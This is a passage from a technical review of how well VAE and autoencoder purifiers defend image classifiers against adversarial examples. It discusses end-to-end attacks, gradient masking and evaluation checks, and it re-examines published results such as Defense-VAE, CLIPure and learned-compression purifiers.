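These purifiers did force the attacker to make larger changes to the images. The increase ranges from 6% for APE-GAN on MNIST to 67% for the same purifier on CIFAR-10, which is not negligible. But the CIFAR-10 distances were tiny to begin with. An ℓ2 distance of 0.43 spread over 3,072 colour values is a typical change of 2 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, and 0.72 is a little over 3. People would struggle to see either change.

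In the same paper, training an ordinary classifier on images with added Gaussian noise and no purifier raised the distance by 30% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, this gain was larger than APE-GAN's.

*MagNet* (2017) originally reported much stronger results against attacks that ignored the autoencoders. Under the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack, it scored 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10, while the undefended classifiers scored 0%.

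In the earlier comparison of APE-GAN's outputs with its attacked inputs (5.8 against 4.3), the direction of the difference is more informative than its size. The 4.3 is hard to reconcile with the average distances in the table, 2.17 and 0.72, and Carlini and Wagner don't say which images it comes from.

### Turning one digit into another

In all of these attacks, the purified image may still look like the original to a person. A VAE can also fail more severely by returning a clean picture of something else.

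Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, were interested in compression. Suppose two people share a VAE and send each other only codes. An attacker who supplies a picture of a kitten might arrange for the receiver's decoder to produce a different picture. Kos and colleagues tried three ways of doing this to VAEs and VAE-GANs, which are VAEs whose decoder also trains against a network that tries to spot fakes:

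- They trained a classifier on the codes and attacked that classifier.
- They changed the input until its reconstruction matched the reconstruction of a chosen target image.
- They changed the input until its code matched the target's code. This latent attack doesn't need to run the decoder.

The latent attack worked best overall. On MNIST, with zero as the target, almost every attacked digit was reconstructed as a zero. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros, whereas the attack that matched the reconstruction directly produced about 5. Random noise of the same size did not noticeably change the MNIST reconstructions.

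These results use the mean code. When Kos and colleagues had the VAE sample its code at random instead, the reconstructions usually changed little and the attack generally still worked.

This is worse for a purifier than leaving some of the perturbation behind, because once the decoder has produced a clean zero, even a perfectly robust classifier will label it "zero". The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites these attacks as a reason for caution about using generative models as defences.

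The attack needs larger perturbations than fooling a classifier does. Their average ℓ2 length on MNIST was 2.96, compared with about 2 for the undefended MNIST classifier in the APE-GAN experiment. On SVHN it was 2.80, well above the 1.74 that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows for a 32 by 32 colour image. Kos and colleagues also found cases where an attack completely fooled the classifier on the codes but the decoder did not produce the target digit. They did not train their VAEs as denoisers or set a fixed budget, so the experiment shows that reconstructions can change class, but not that this happens within the usual limits on perturbation size.

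### Defense-VAE, retested

The most direct evidence about a denoising VAE comes from Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026), in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*. They used Defense-VAE as a baseline for their own method and attacked it both ways on CIFAR-10. The classifier was ResNet-18, and the attack was 20 steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

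| System | Clean accuracy | Classifier-only attack | End-to-end attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 alone | 94.40% | 0.03% | (same attack) |
| With Defense-VAE | 67.47% | 65.92% | 0.71% |

The classifier-only attack lowers Defense-VAE's accuracy by less than two points, so by that test alone the purifier appears to remove almost all of the attack's effect. When the attacker also differentiates through the VAE, accuracy falls almost to zero in only 20 steps.

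The 65.92% is higher than the 44% average that Li and Ji reported for CIFAR-10, but neither figure gives any hint of the 0.71%.

The 67.47% also supplies a figure that Li and Ji did not report, the clean accuracy through their VAE. Defense-VAE lowered this classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 27 points. It raised accuracy by 66 points against attackers who ignored the VAE, but by only 0.7 points against attackers who differentiated through it. With all errors weighted equally, the VAE would reduce total errors only if more than 29% of inputs were adversarial in the first case, and more than 98% in the second.

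The exact numbers may not be reliable, because Matsumura and colleagues do not describe how they trained their copy of Defense-VAE, and a weaker copy might lose more clean accuracy than the original. But a better copy would have to be very different to change the end-to-end result. Any mistake in the attack would also tend to make the measured accuracy too high, and it is already very low.

### Thirty points from a detector

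Matsumura and colleagues' method, DSVDD-VAE, scores 30.28% under the same end-to-end attack. They describe this as an improvement of about 30 percentage points over Defense-VAE, which is easy to misread as a gain in classification accuracy.

DSVDD-VAE purifies images and also tries to detect adversarial ones. During training, the VAE learns to place the codes of each class near a fixed centre. At test time, the system adds the distance from the image's code to the nearest centre to a weighted reconstruction error, and flags the image if the total is too high. An attack counts as defeated if the system flags the image or classifies it correctly.

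Of the attacked images, the system classified 0.18% correctly and flagged 30.10%. The purifier therefore did slightly worse than Defense-VAE, and the detector supplied practically the whole score. The same detector also flagged 9.19% of clean images. With a stricter threshold it flagged 0.97% of clean images and 19.93% of attacked ones, so it does pick up a real difference between the two. (The paper's discussion gives 25.59% where its results table has 30.28%, without explaining the gap.)

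An attacker who knows about the detector should try to evade it. Matsumura and colleagues tested such an attack by adding the anomaly score to its objective, and the defence's score rose to 54.37%. They conclude that the attacker must trade off fooling the classifier against staying close to a class centre.

Part of that may be true, but the system can't be 54% robust, because an attacker can always give the anomaly score a weight of zero, which brings the figure back to 30.28%. Matsumura and colleagues agree that zero was the best weight they tried.

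A smarter attacker would do better. About 70% of the images from the simpler attack already fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Because the attacker has a copy of the detector, they can easily keep those images and work only on the rest. Carlini and Wagner's penalty for MagNet's detectors worked in a similar way. The 30.28% is therefore an upper bound on the remaining robustness, and probably a loose one.

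AdMVAE, a VAE purifier from 2022 and another baseline in the same study, kept more accuracy. It hides parts of the image, replaces features of the code with stored features of clean images, and adds random noise. Its accuracy was 86.33% on clean images, 76.25% under the classifier-only attack and 37.66% under the end-to-end attack. Matsumura and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients over several random draws, so some of the 37.66% may be due to noisy gradients weakening the attack rather than to robustness.

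### Does denoising training help at all?

Defense-VAE trains on stored adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Defense Mechanisms based on AutoEncoder Reconstructions against Carlini-Wagner* (Hlihor, Volpi and Malagò, 2020) is the closest test of VAEs that train on random noise instead. It compares plain autoencoders and VAEs with denoising versions of each, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and photographs of Belgian traffic signs. All the models encoded each image as 128 numbers, and the noise used to train the denoising versions had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.4.

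The attack was Carlini-Wagner, run through the autoencoder and classifier and modified so that no pixel could change by more than a fixed ε. On the two greyscale datasets, ε ranged from 0.05 to 0.3.

Denoising improved robustness in some cases and did no apparent harm in the others. The denoising VAE was clearly more robust than the ordinary one on MNIST, but not on Fashion-MNIST. Stronger noise during training also helped both plain autoencoders and VAEs. Hlihor and colleagues plot their accuracies as curves without listing the values, so it is easier to compare the versions than to tell exactly how robust each one was.

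Attacks moved the codes of VAEs and plain autoencoders by similar amounts, but the KL penalty packs a VAE's codes into a much smaller region, about a third as wide. The same movement therefore takes a VAE's code further relative to the distances between the codes of different images. Denoising training reduced the movement. The KL penalty tidies the space of codes, but it also brings wrong classes closer, which the case for VAE purifiers tends to leave out.

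Hlihor and colleagues ran the attack for only 100 steps, compared with up to 10,000 in each round of the original Carlini-Wagner attack, so a longer search might have found more adversarial examples.

Adding extra noise to the code at test time made the VAE more robust to large perturbations but somewhat less accurate on clean images. This result should be read with caution because the attacker switched off the sampling while computing the attack. The attack also set the margin κ to zero, so a small random shift in the code could easily restore the correct classification. An attack that averaged over random draws or required a larger margin would be a fairer test of this defence.

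None of the end-to-end studies described here attacks PuVAE. Hlihor and colleagues cite it as an earlier VAE defence but built their own models. There is no particular reason to expect PuVAE to withstand such an attack better than the other defences did.

*Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience* (Kyatham, Mishra and colleagues, 2019) did test a related purifier, LQ-VAE, against an attack on the full system. LQ-VAE was trained on clean images only and rounds each of the 64 numbers in its code to +1 or −1. The attack replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation, as in BPDA. Accuracy under this attack was 83.70% on MNIST and 57.41% on Fashion-MNIST.

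These figures are much better than Defense-VAE's, but the datasets were easier and the attack was one-step FGSM, which can be very misleading here. *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested plain autoencoders on MNIST. One-step FGSM left 50% accuracy at a budget of 80/255, close to the 0.3 that Kyatham and colleagues used, while PGD at the same budget left 2.45%. LQ-VAE might do better than that under PGD, but we can't tell from its published result.

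### Which systems gain and which lose?

The evidence so far seems mixed. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders made their classifiers easier to attack, while APE-GAN and MagNet made theirs a little harder. Three more studies help explain the difference.

Kim and colleagues put an ordinary autoencoder in front of standard classifiers and computed all their gradient attacks through both. The autoencoder lowered accuracy on clean images by almost nothing, and it raised accuracy under attack in every case, though often by very little.

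Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, trained a denoising autoencoder on Gaussian noise of varying strength. Some of its connections carry detail past the narrow part of the network, so it blurs photographs less than a VAE does. They propose a more elaborate way of using it, but also report results for a single pass through the autoencoder. Under an iterative gradient attack on the classifier alone, accuracy with a single pass was 91% on MNIST and 37% on CIFAR-10. When the attack went through the autoencoder as well, accuracy fell to 79.9% and 19.9%. On ImageNet, top-ten accuracy fell from about 90% to 13.4%.

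In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) put three purifiers in front of classifiers that adversarial training had already made somewhat robust. The purifiers were HGD, APE-G (a version of APE-GAN) and NRP (from 2020).

The table lists accuracies in per cent under PGD or a similar iterative attack, with the gradient taken through the purifier where there is one. Kalaria and colleagues give their CIFAR-10 perturbation budget only indirectly, and it appears to be 8/255.

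| Purifier | Study | Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Classifier alone | With purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Kim and colleagues | MNIST, 20/255 | 30.6 | 71.2 |
| Denoising autoencoder | Kalaria and colleagues | MNIST, 0.1 | 12.9 | 79.9 |
| Plain autoencoder | Kim and colleagues | MNIST, 80/255 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Plain autoencoder | Kim and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 5/255 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Denoising autoencoder | Kalaria and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.2 | 19.9 |
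| Defense-VAE | Matsumura and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| APE-G, adversarially trained classifier | Zhou and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.3 | 27.4 |
| NRP, adversarially trained classifier | Zhou and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.3 | 13.7 |
| HGD, adversarially trained classifier | Zhou and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.3 | 7.9 |

The large gains are all on MNIST with small budgets. That fits the earlier calculation for a black-or-white pixel. At 80/255, close to the standard MNIST budget, the gain has almost vanished. Kim and colleagues found that the autoencoder made the MNIST system's gradients smaller, and accept that this may have weakened their attack and inflated the result.

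The 19.9% that Kalaria and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 would probably fall under a longer attack, though it's hard to say by how much. Their formula for the number of attack steps gives 18 at this budget, far fewer than gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 usually need to converge.

The gains on undefended classifiers also have a statistical cause. If a classifier alone scores 0.03% at a fixed perturbation budget, adding a purifier can't noticeably lower that score. Harm from the purifier can show up only in a different measure, such as the smallest successful change, which Gu and Rigazio used, or with a classifier that already has some robust accuracy.

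Zhou and colleagues used the latter, and HGD removed more than four-fifths of the classifier's robust accuracy. Clean accuracy was 82.4% without a purifier and between 82.4% and 82.6% with one, so a defender who checked only ordinary images would not have noticed the loss. The same pattern appeared with two other adversarial training methods.

The reason is probably that adversarial training teaches a classifier to tolerate changes of up to 8/255 in its input, and the changes are larger than that after purification. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the average distance from the original image was 7.51 before purification and 18.68 after. They don't state the units, but 7.51 is just under 8, which suggests an average change per colour value on the scale from 0 to 255. If so, the average change in the classifier's input was more than twice the maximum it was trained to tolerate.

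Kim and colleagues saw the same difference between datasets when they added their autoencoder to adversarially trained classifiers. Robust accuracy rose on MNIST but fell on CIFAR-10.

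## When does a differentiable purifier still mask its gradients?

Training a VAE purifier ensures that an attacker can compute gradients through it, but following those gradients may not lead to an adversarial example, even where one exists. If an end-to-end attack fails, the purifier may be robust or the gradients may be bad.

Gradient masking can make a defence look robust by causing attacks to fail, so it is a concern only for the accuracy that remains under attack. It can't explain Defense-VAE's 0.71% accuracy under end-to-end attack, because the attack found an adversarial example for nearly every image. It may explain some of AdMVAE's 37.66% accuracy in the same study.

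### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye and colleagues follow a 2017 paper by Papernot and others in saying that a defence masks its gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for making adversarial examples. They reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. A network can also learn misleading gradients during training without being designed to.

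They describe three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding causes them, and so do numerical errors. A fully differentiable operation can cause them too, if following its slope doesn't raise the loss over longer distances.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. A gradient from a single random draw can be a poor estimate of the average.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, in which the output of one network evaluation becomes the input of the next.

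Attackers use BPDA against shattered gradients and EOT against stochastic ones. For long chains of computation, Athalye and colleagues search over a different variable, chosen so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain.

The 2018 paper "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, all of which were said to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the defence. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

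The partial success was against Defense-GAN, the purifier that searches for the code whose generated image is closest to the input. Its designers had attacked it by differentiating through every step of the search. Even with no limit on the ℓ2 size of the change, that attack fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, so these low rates were a sign that the gradients were broken.

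Athalye and colleagues first avoided the search altogether. They looked for adversarial examples among the images that the generator G can produce, by minimising over codes z

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · loss(G(z))

This gradient passes through the generator only once. The attack found an adversarial example every time, at an average ℓ2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. The generator can produce such an image, so a perfect version of Defense-GAN would return it unchanged, and the classifier would get it wrong.

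The real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly, so it ends up at a different code and the adversarial image loses its effect. A second attack used BPDA on the real system and reduced accuracy to 55%, with successful changes of up to about 4.0 in ℓ2 length. The search errors do disrupt some attacks, but BPDA gives only approximate gradients, so a better attack might reduce accuracy further.

### Where a VAE purifier can mask

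An ordinary VAE finds its code in one pass, so it doesn't have Defense-GAN's long chain of optimisation steps. Several other parts of a VAE purifier can still give an attacker misleading gradients.

If the purifier samples its code, each draw gives a different gradient. Suppose the average loss rises at a rate of 0.1 as one pixel gets brighter, and the estimate from a single draw has a standard deviation of 1. One draw gives the correct sign about 54% of the time, the average of 20 draws about 67%, and the average of 400 draws about 98%. PGD with one draw per step still makes progress, because a small bias towards the right sign adds up over many steps, but an attack with few steps may appear to have failed. PuVAE samples with only a tenth of its training noise, so this should be a minor problem for it.

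Saturated output units may also mask gradients. PuVAE's decoder ends in a sigmoid, which keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's slope at an output s is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.001 for a pixel at 0.999. Images of digits consist mostly of nearly black and nearly white pixels, so most of the gradient is lost at this layer.

PGD uses only the signs of the gradients, so small gradients alone don't stop it. The problem is that the grey pixels at the edge of a stroke dominate the gradient, while the solid pixels contribute almost nothing, even if a larger change to the code would flip them. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an output close enough to 1 also rounds to exactly 1, and its slope becomes exactly zero. An attacker can avoid this by using a gentler slope for the sigmoid in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can improve the gradients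 of a network that is already differentiable.

A zero gradient can be correct rather than a sign of masking. The KL penalty can push a code dimension so close to the prior that the decoder learns to ignore it. Changing that dimension then has no effect on the output, so the gradient with respect to it should be zero. The purifier also carries less information about the image as a result.

In PuVAE, however, this insensitivity can hide a weakness. Hwang and colleagues weighted the KL penalty so heavily that each reconstruction depends mainly on the label and very little on the latent code. An attacker who differentiates through the chosen reconstruction therefore finds almost no gradient, and the purifier appears robust.

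But PuVAE still has to choose among its ten reconstructions by their distance from the input. As an approximation, treat them as fixed pictures. If r_y is the picture for the correct class and r_j the picture for a wrong one, the smallest ℓ2 change to the input x that makes PuVAE switch from r_y to r_j is

(‖x − r_j‖² − ‖x − r_y‖²) / (2‖r_j − r_y‖)

The attacker does this by moving the image in the direction from r_y to r_j, which requires no gradient through the network. Hwang and colleagues did not test such an attack.

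Some purifiers improve the image or its code in many small steps. This brings back the long chain, because the gradient at an early step depends on the Jacobians of all the later ones. Over 200 steps, the gradient shrinks to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ of its original size if each step multiplies it by 0.8, and grows by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁵ if each multiplies it by 1.2.

### Testing for masking

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues turn similar ideas into a checklist. In their work on compression, Räber and colleagues add a useful control, replacing the purifier's gradient with random numbers.

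| Check | Expected if the gradients are sound | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| More steps and random starts | Accuracy levels off | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Very large budget | Accuracy falls to chance or below | Accuracy stays high |
| Iterated against one-step attack | The iterated attack is stronger | The one-step attack is stronger |
| Gradient-free attack or random search | Finds little that the gradient attack missed | Beats the gradient attack |
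| Attack transferred from a similar model | Weaker than the end-to-end attack | Stronger than the end-to-end attack |
| Gradient size, and a random-vector control | Gradients are not zero and beat random vectors | Gradients are zero or no better than random |

The large-budget check works because a big enough budget makes classification impossible. With pixels between 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No system can then do better than guessing, so measured accuracy above that level means the attack is failing.

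Thermometer encoding, one of the defences in the 2018 case study, failed the transfer check. It replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' gradient attack, but only 67% on examples transferred from another model. Athalye and colleagues then lowered its accuracy to 30% with BPDA.

These checks are better at revealing masking than at ruling it out. In the earlier example with two features, the classifier-only attack passes the large-budget check because it succeeds with a large budget, but it fails with a budget of 1 even though the input is not safe at that budget. Accuracy that levels off as the attack gets longer isn't conclusive either, because accuracy also levels off, immediately, when the attack's gradients are useless.

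Gradient-free attacks can also miss weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues warn that they perform poorly against randomised models, which include any VAE that samples its code. They also recommend comparing attacks image by image, because two attacks that each leave 40% accuracy may together leave almost none if they fail on different images. They caution that even a defence that passes every item on their checklist may be completely ineffective.

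### Robust features or masked gradients?

Kim and colleagues argue that autoencoders are robust because of the features they learn, not because of gradient masking. Their plain autoencoder passes two of the checks. On MNIST with ε = 80/255, PGD was far stronger than one-step FGSM, as expected without masking. Transferred attacks were also much weaker than direct ones, even when the substitute had the same structure as the target, including the autoencoder. In that case, transferred PGD examples left 71.9% accuracy, compared with 2.45% for PGD through the target itself. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 10/255, the figures were 44.9% and 0.55%.

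Another of their comparisons suggests that some of the gain on MNIST does come from weaker gradients. The bare classifier had about 70% accuracy under both a direct FGSM attack and a transferred one with a budget four times as large. Adding the autoencoder raised accuracy to 89% under the direct attack but only to 73% under the transferred one. However, the larger budget could make the transferred attack's perturbations harder to remove.

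Their measurement of gradient size doesn't show whether the purifier masks gradients. They write that gradients shrank on MNIST, but their printed averages rise from 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.3 × 10⁻³. They also measured the gradients of the classifier's final probabilities, and these gradients shrink whenever the classifier becomes more confident, whether or not the purifier masks anything.

To test the idea about features, Kim and colleagues trained an encoder whose code fed both a decoder and a classifier, and varied the weight λ on reconstruction. Accuracy under PGD with ε = 20/255 rose from 28.8% without the reconstruction loss to 39.9% with λ = 4, then fell at larger values of λ. They suggest that reconstruction teaches the encoder features unrelated to class, which are harder for an attack on the class to exploit.

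This is reasonable evidence that reconstruction can help at small budgets. But the classifier in this experiment takes the latent code as input, while a purifier's classifier gets a decoded image. The benefit also nearly disappears at ε = 50/255, where accuracy rises only from 0.02% to 0.51%. At larger budgets the full systems keep only 2.45% and 0.55% accuracy, so there is very little robustness for either theory to explain.

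### Purifiers that run an optimisation

In APuDAE, Kalaria and colleagues try to make the end-to-end attack impossible. Instead of passing the denoising autoencoder's output to the classifier, they use the autoencoder to edit the input. If r(x) is the reconstruction and E(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖² is the reconstruction error, each step is

x ← x − α ∇E(x)

The purifier typically takes 12 to 18 of these steps. Kalaria and colleagues call the process non-differentiable and list this and sharper images as advantages.

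An attacker can differentiate through the basic version of APuDAE. The derivative of one step is I − αH, where I is the identity matrix and H holds the second derivatives of E. Standard software can multiply a vector by H without building the whole matrix. The defence therefore makes the attack require more computation but doesn't prevent it, and its chain of 15 steps is short compared with Defense-GAN's.

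Kalaria and colleagues tried two attacks of their own. One approximates APuDAE by a single pass through the autoencoder. The other attacks the classifier with an added term for the reconstruction error, to make the purifier change the image less. On CIFAR-10, the best version of APuDAE kept 68.0% accuracy under the single-pass attack and 50.7% under the reconstruction-error attack. Using the autoencoder's output directly gave accuracies of 19.9% and 27.5%, respectively.

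The 68.0% is only about five points below the best result against an attack that ignores the purifier, which suggests a poor approximation more than a strong defence. As Kalaria and colleagues describe the attack, the single pass seems to replace APuDAE in both the forward and backward directions. Athalye and colleagues found this much less effective than running the real defence forwards. (The printed formula omits the purifier, but the drop to 19.9% for the plain autoencoder suggests the experiment included it.) Kalaria and colleagues report no attack through the purifier's actual steps and no gradient-free attack, so even 50.7% may be far too high.

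A long chain of purification steps can mask gradients even when each step is differentiable, as results for repeated JPEG compression show. Räber and colleagues defended an ImageNet classifier by compressing each image 50 times in a row, and attacked it with PGD at ε = 8/255 through a smooth version of JPEG. When the attack differentiated through all 50 rounds, accuracy was 67.9%, only two points below clean accuracy. Accuracy fell to 58.8% when the attack differentiated through ten rounds, 43.6% through five, and 7.1% through one. A system that compressed each image only once kept 5.5%, so the other 49 rounds added almost no robustness.

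The clearest case of accidental masking is in *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025). CLIP encodes images and captions in a shared space, and classifies an image by finding the class description with the closest code. CLIPure purifies the image's code in ten steps of gradient ascent. CLIPure-Cos moves it towards the code for the unfinished caption "a photo of a.", while CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model of image codes.

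CLIPure-Cos appeared to keep 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 against an attack that should have had full knowledge of the defence. In a revised version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues explain that this result was a mistake. Each purification step uses a gradient, so, as with APuDAE, the attacker needs second derivatives. The software tracks these only when an option is turned on. It was off, so the attack treated the direction of every purification step as a constant.

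In their original results, doubling the attack budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered the average accuracy of CLIPure-Cos across 13 datasets only from 68.8% to 67.4%, and the accuracy of CLIPure-Diff rose slightly on three of the datasets. This was a warning that the gradients might be masked. They had run only the gradient-based part of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The full collection includes Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. When they later ran it on CIFAR-10 at the original budget, the accuracy of CLIPure-Cos fell from 91.1% to 3.32%.

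Zhang and colleagues think the ten updates in CLIPure-Cos nearly cancel out, which would explain why the purifier barely changes clean accuracy. If so, it did almost nothing, and the faulty gradient accounted for the whole 91.1%.

CLIPure-Diff did much better under Square Attack, with an average accuracy of about 59% across the 13 datasets. But it adds random noise at each step, and gradient-free attacks work poorly on randomised models. Under BPDA its accuracy was 0.1%. The revised paper's closing summary still calls CLIPure-Diff exceedingly robust, and an older table still lists 94.6% for it under BPDA. Neither outweighs the 0.1%, because once one attack has found adversarial examples within the budget for nearly every image, another attack's failure to find them is not evidence that the defence is robust.

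The reported advantage over adversarially trained versions of CLIP is also doubtful. In the new comparison, both versions have a clean accuracy of 73.45%, almost identical to ordinary CLIP's, but in an earlier table they have 61.1% and 54.2%. Zhang and colleagues may have tested ordinary CLIP by mistake.

### Does learned compression resist attack?

Learned image compression is closely related to the VAE. An encoder turns the image into a code, the system rounds the code to store it in few bits, and a decoder rebuilds the image. Training balances the length of the stored code against reconstruction quality, much as a VAE balances its KL penalty against reconstruction error.

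Räber and colleagues used several of these systems as purifiers for ImageNet. They argue that the important property is realism, how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images. A realistic decoder fills in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where compression has discarded the original. Hyperprior and ELIC are designed for accurate reconstruction, HiFiC is designed for realism, and CRDR has an adjustable realism setting.

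The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier at ε = 4/255. The end-to-end attack is ten steps of PGD. In the last two columns, the attacker uses BPDA, and the stand-in for the purifier is either the identity function or a network trained to imitate it.

| Purifier | Clean | Classifier-only | End-to-end | Identity stand-in | Trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
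| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 58.8 | 16.4 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 |

Hyperprior's gradients are useless to an attacker. The end-to-end attack had no effect, and even the attack that ignored the purifier did far better. Räber and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the gradients with random vectors. After 400 steps at ε = 16/255, accuracy was 77.8% with the real gradients and 76.6% with the random ones. They don't identify the cause, but one possibility is the rounding of the code, which passes back no gradient unless the software supplies a substitute. An evaluator who ran only PGD through the full system, for any number of steps, would have reported nearly perfect robustness for a purifier whose true robust accuracy is 1% or less.

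CRDR's gradients are clearly useful to an attacker, since the end-to-end attack is the strongest in its rows. But ten steps were too few. For the high-realism version at ε = 4/255, accuracy fell from 36.1% with 10 steps to 23.3% with 50, 20.8% with 100 and 19.2% with 400, by which point it had nearly levelled off. At ε = 16/255, the 400-step attack reduced accuracy to 1.3%.

Realism still seems to help after the longer attack. The high-realism version kept 19.2% accuracy and the low-realism version 7.7%. Part of the gap arises because the high-realism version had higher clean accuracy to begin with, but it also kept a larger share of that accuracy, 31% compared with 17%.

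Räber and colleagues accept that CRDR does some masking, but conclude that masking doesn't explain the benefit of realism. They plotted how the loss varies around an image and found it much more jagged with CRDR than without, but about equally jagged at both realism settings. This supports their view that realism doesn't add to the masking, though jaggedness is only a rough measure of how badly an attack will do.

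They also point out that at ε = 16/255, the attack using the trained stand-in left 8.0% accuracy, while the attack using CRDR's true gradient left 13.9%, and they read this as a sign of masking. The comparison is unfair because the stand-in attack had 100 steps and the true-gradient attack had ten. With 100 steps, the true-gradient attack left only 2.5%. Better evidence of masking is that when CRDR was applied several times in a row, an attack that differentiated through only some of the rounds did better than one that differentiated through all of them, as with JPEG.

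The 19.2% is therefore an upper bound that has held up under one important check, a much longer attack. Räber and colleagues don't report a gradient-free attack on CRDR. Square Attack would be a natural next test because CRDR is deterministic, so randomness shouldn't interfere with the attack.

Even if the figure holds, it is modest. Räber and colleagues also tested 11 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, which kept between 58% and 71% accuracy under PGD at the same budget without a purifier. Adding high-realism CRDR lowered the robust accuracy of all 11 by four to six points.

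## Can a VAE purifier be made to withstand an attacker who knows it?

Adversarially trained classifiers have kept more accuracy under attack than most of the purifiers described so far, so an obvious fix is to train the purifier adversarially too. Other fixes adjust the image at test time, rebuild it from a robust classifier's activations, or replace its fine detail. Another adds random noise, which allows a proof that any successful attack must move the image at least a certain distance.

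### Adversarial training for the purifier

Defense-VAE is trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples made to fool the classifier without the purifier. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that such examples can fail even against a defence with no robustness, so they are poor examples for training a defence as well as for testing it.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, recompute the adversarial examples throughout training, using gradients through the autoencoder and the classifier together. The classifier's weights stay fixed. Only the autoencoder's weights φ change:

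minimise over φ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(f(P_φ(x + δ)), y) + λ · d(P_φ(x), x) ]

The first term is the adversarial training loss from Mądry and colleagues, with the purifier now included in the attacked system. The second penalises changes to clean images, where d measures the difference between two images and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Once the purifier learns to block one perturbation, the next run of PGD searches for another, so the training examples continue to target the purifier's current weaknesses.

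These purifiers are plain autoencoders, with no random code or KL penalty. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues use a U-Net, whose skip connections carry detail around its narrow middle.

The table compares this purifier with an adversarially trained classifier. All accuracies are percentages, and every attack targets the complete system.

| Attack | MNIST, trained purifier | MNIST, trained classifier | CIFAR-10, trained purifier | CIFAR-10, trained classifier |
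|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.5 | 63.5 | 71.1 |
| FGSM | 96.9 | 98.0 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| PGD | 94.8 | 97.2 | 43.6 | 48.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner (ℓ2) | 82.7 | 93.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

HGD, the denoiser that trains on stored examples, kept only 1.3% accuracy under PGD on MNIST and 9.7% on CIFAR-10 in the same tests. HGD and the new purifier also differ in other ways, but these results are good evidence that recomputing the examples matters.

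The exact figures are less reliable. Li and colleagues tested with the same PGD settings they used in training, which on CIFAR-10 meant only ten steps. They give the CIFAR-10 budget for PGD as 1/255, which is probably a misprint for 8/255, because PGD did more damage than FGSM did at 8/255, even to the adversarially trained classifier.

The Carlini-Wagner result on MNIST is also suspicious. Li and colleagues state no limit on the size of the change, so an accuracy of 82.7% means the search failed on most images. The same is true of the adversarially trained classifier's 93.0%.

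It is debatable whether this autoencoder is still a purifier. On MNIST, Li and colleagues set λ to zero, so nothing in the loss requires the output to resemble the input. The autoencoder is just the trainable front part of a larger classifier. On CIFAR-10, training only that part gave lower clean and robust accuracy than training the whole classifier. It also reduced clean accuracy by 26 points from the undefended network's 89.2%.

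The designer gains an autoencoder that can be reused with other classifiers. Li and colleagues trained the autoencoder with one MNIST classifier and then attached it to four others. Under end-to-end PGD, three convolutional classifiers kept 88% to 91% accuracy, while one without convolutional layers kept 72%. Training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once raised that 72% to 85%. They did not test reuse on CIFAR-10, where training a separate robust classifier each time takes more computation.

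The same training would work for a VAE, although its narrow code would probably reduce clean accuracy on photographs even further.

### Adjusting the image at test time

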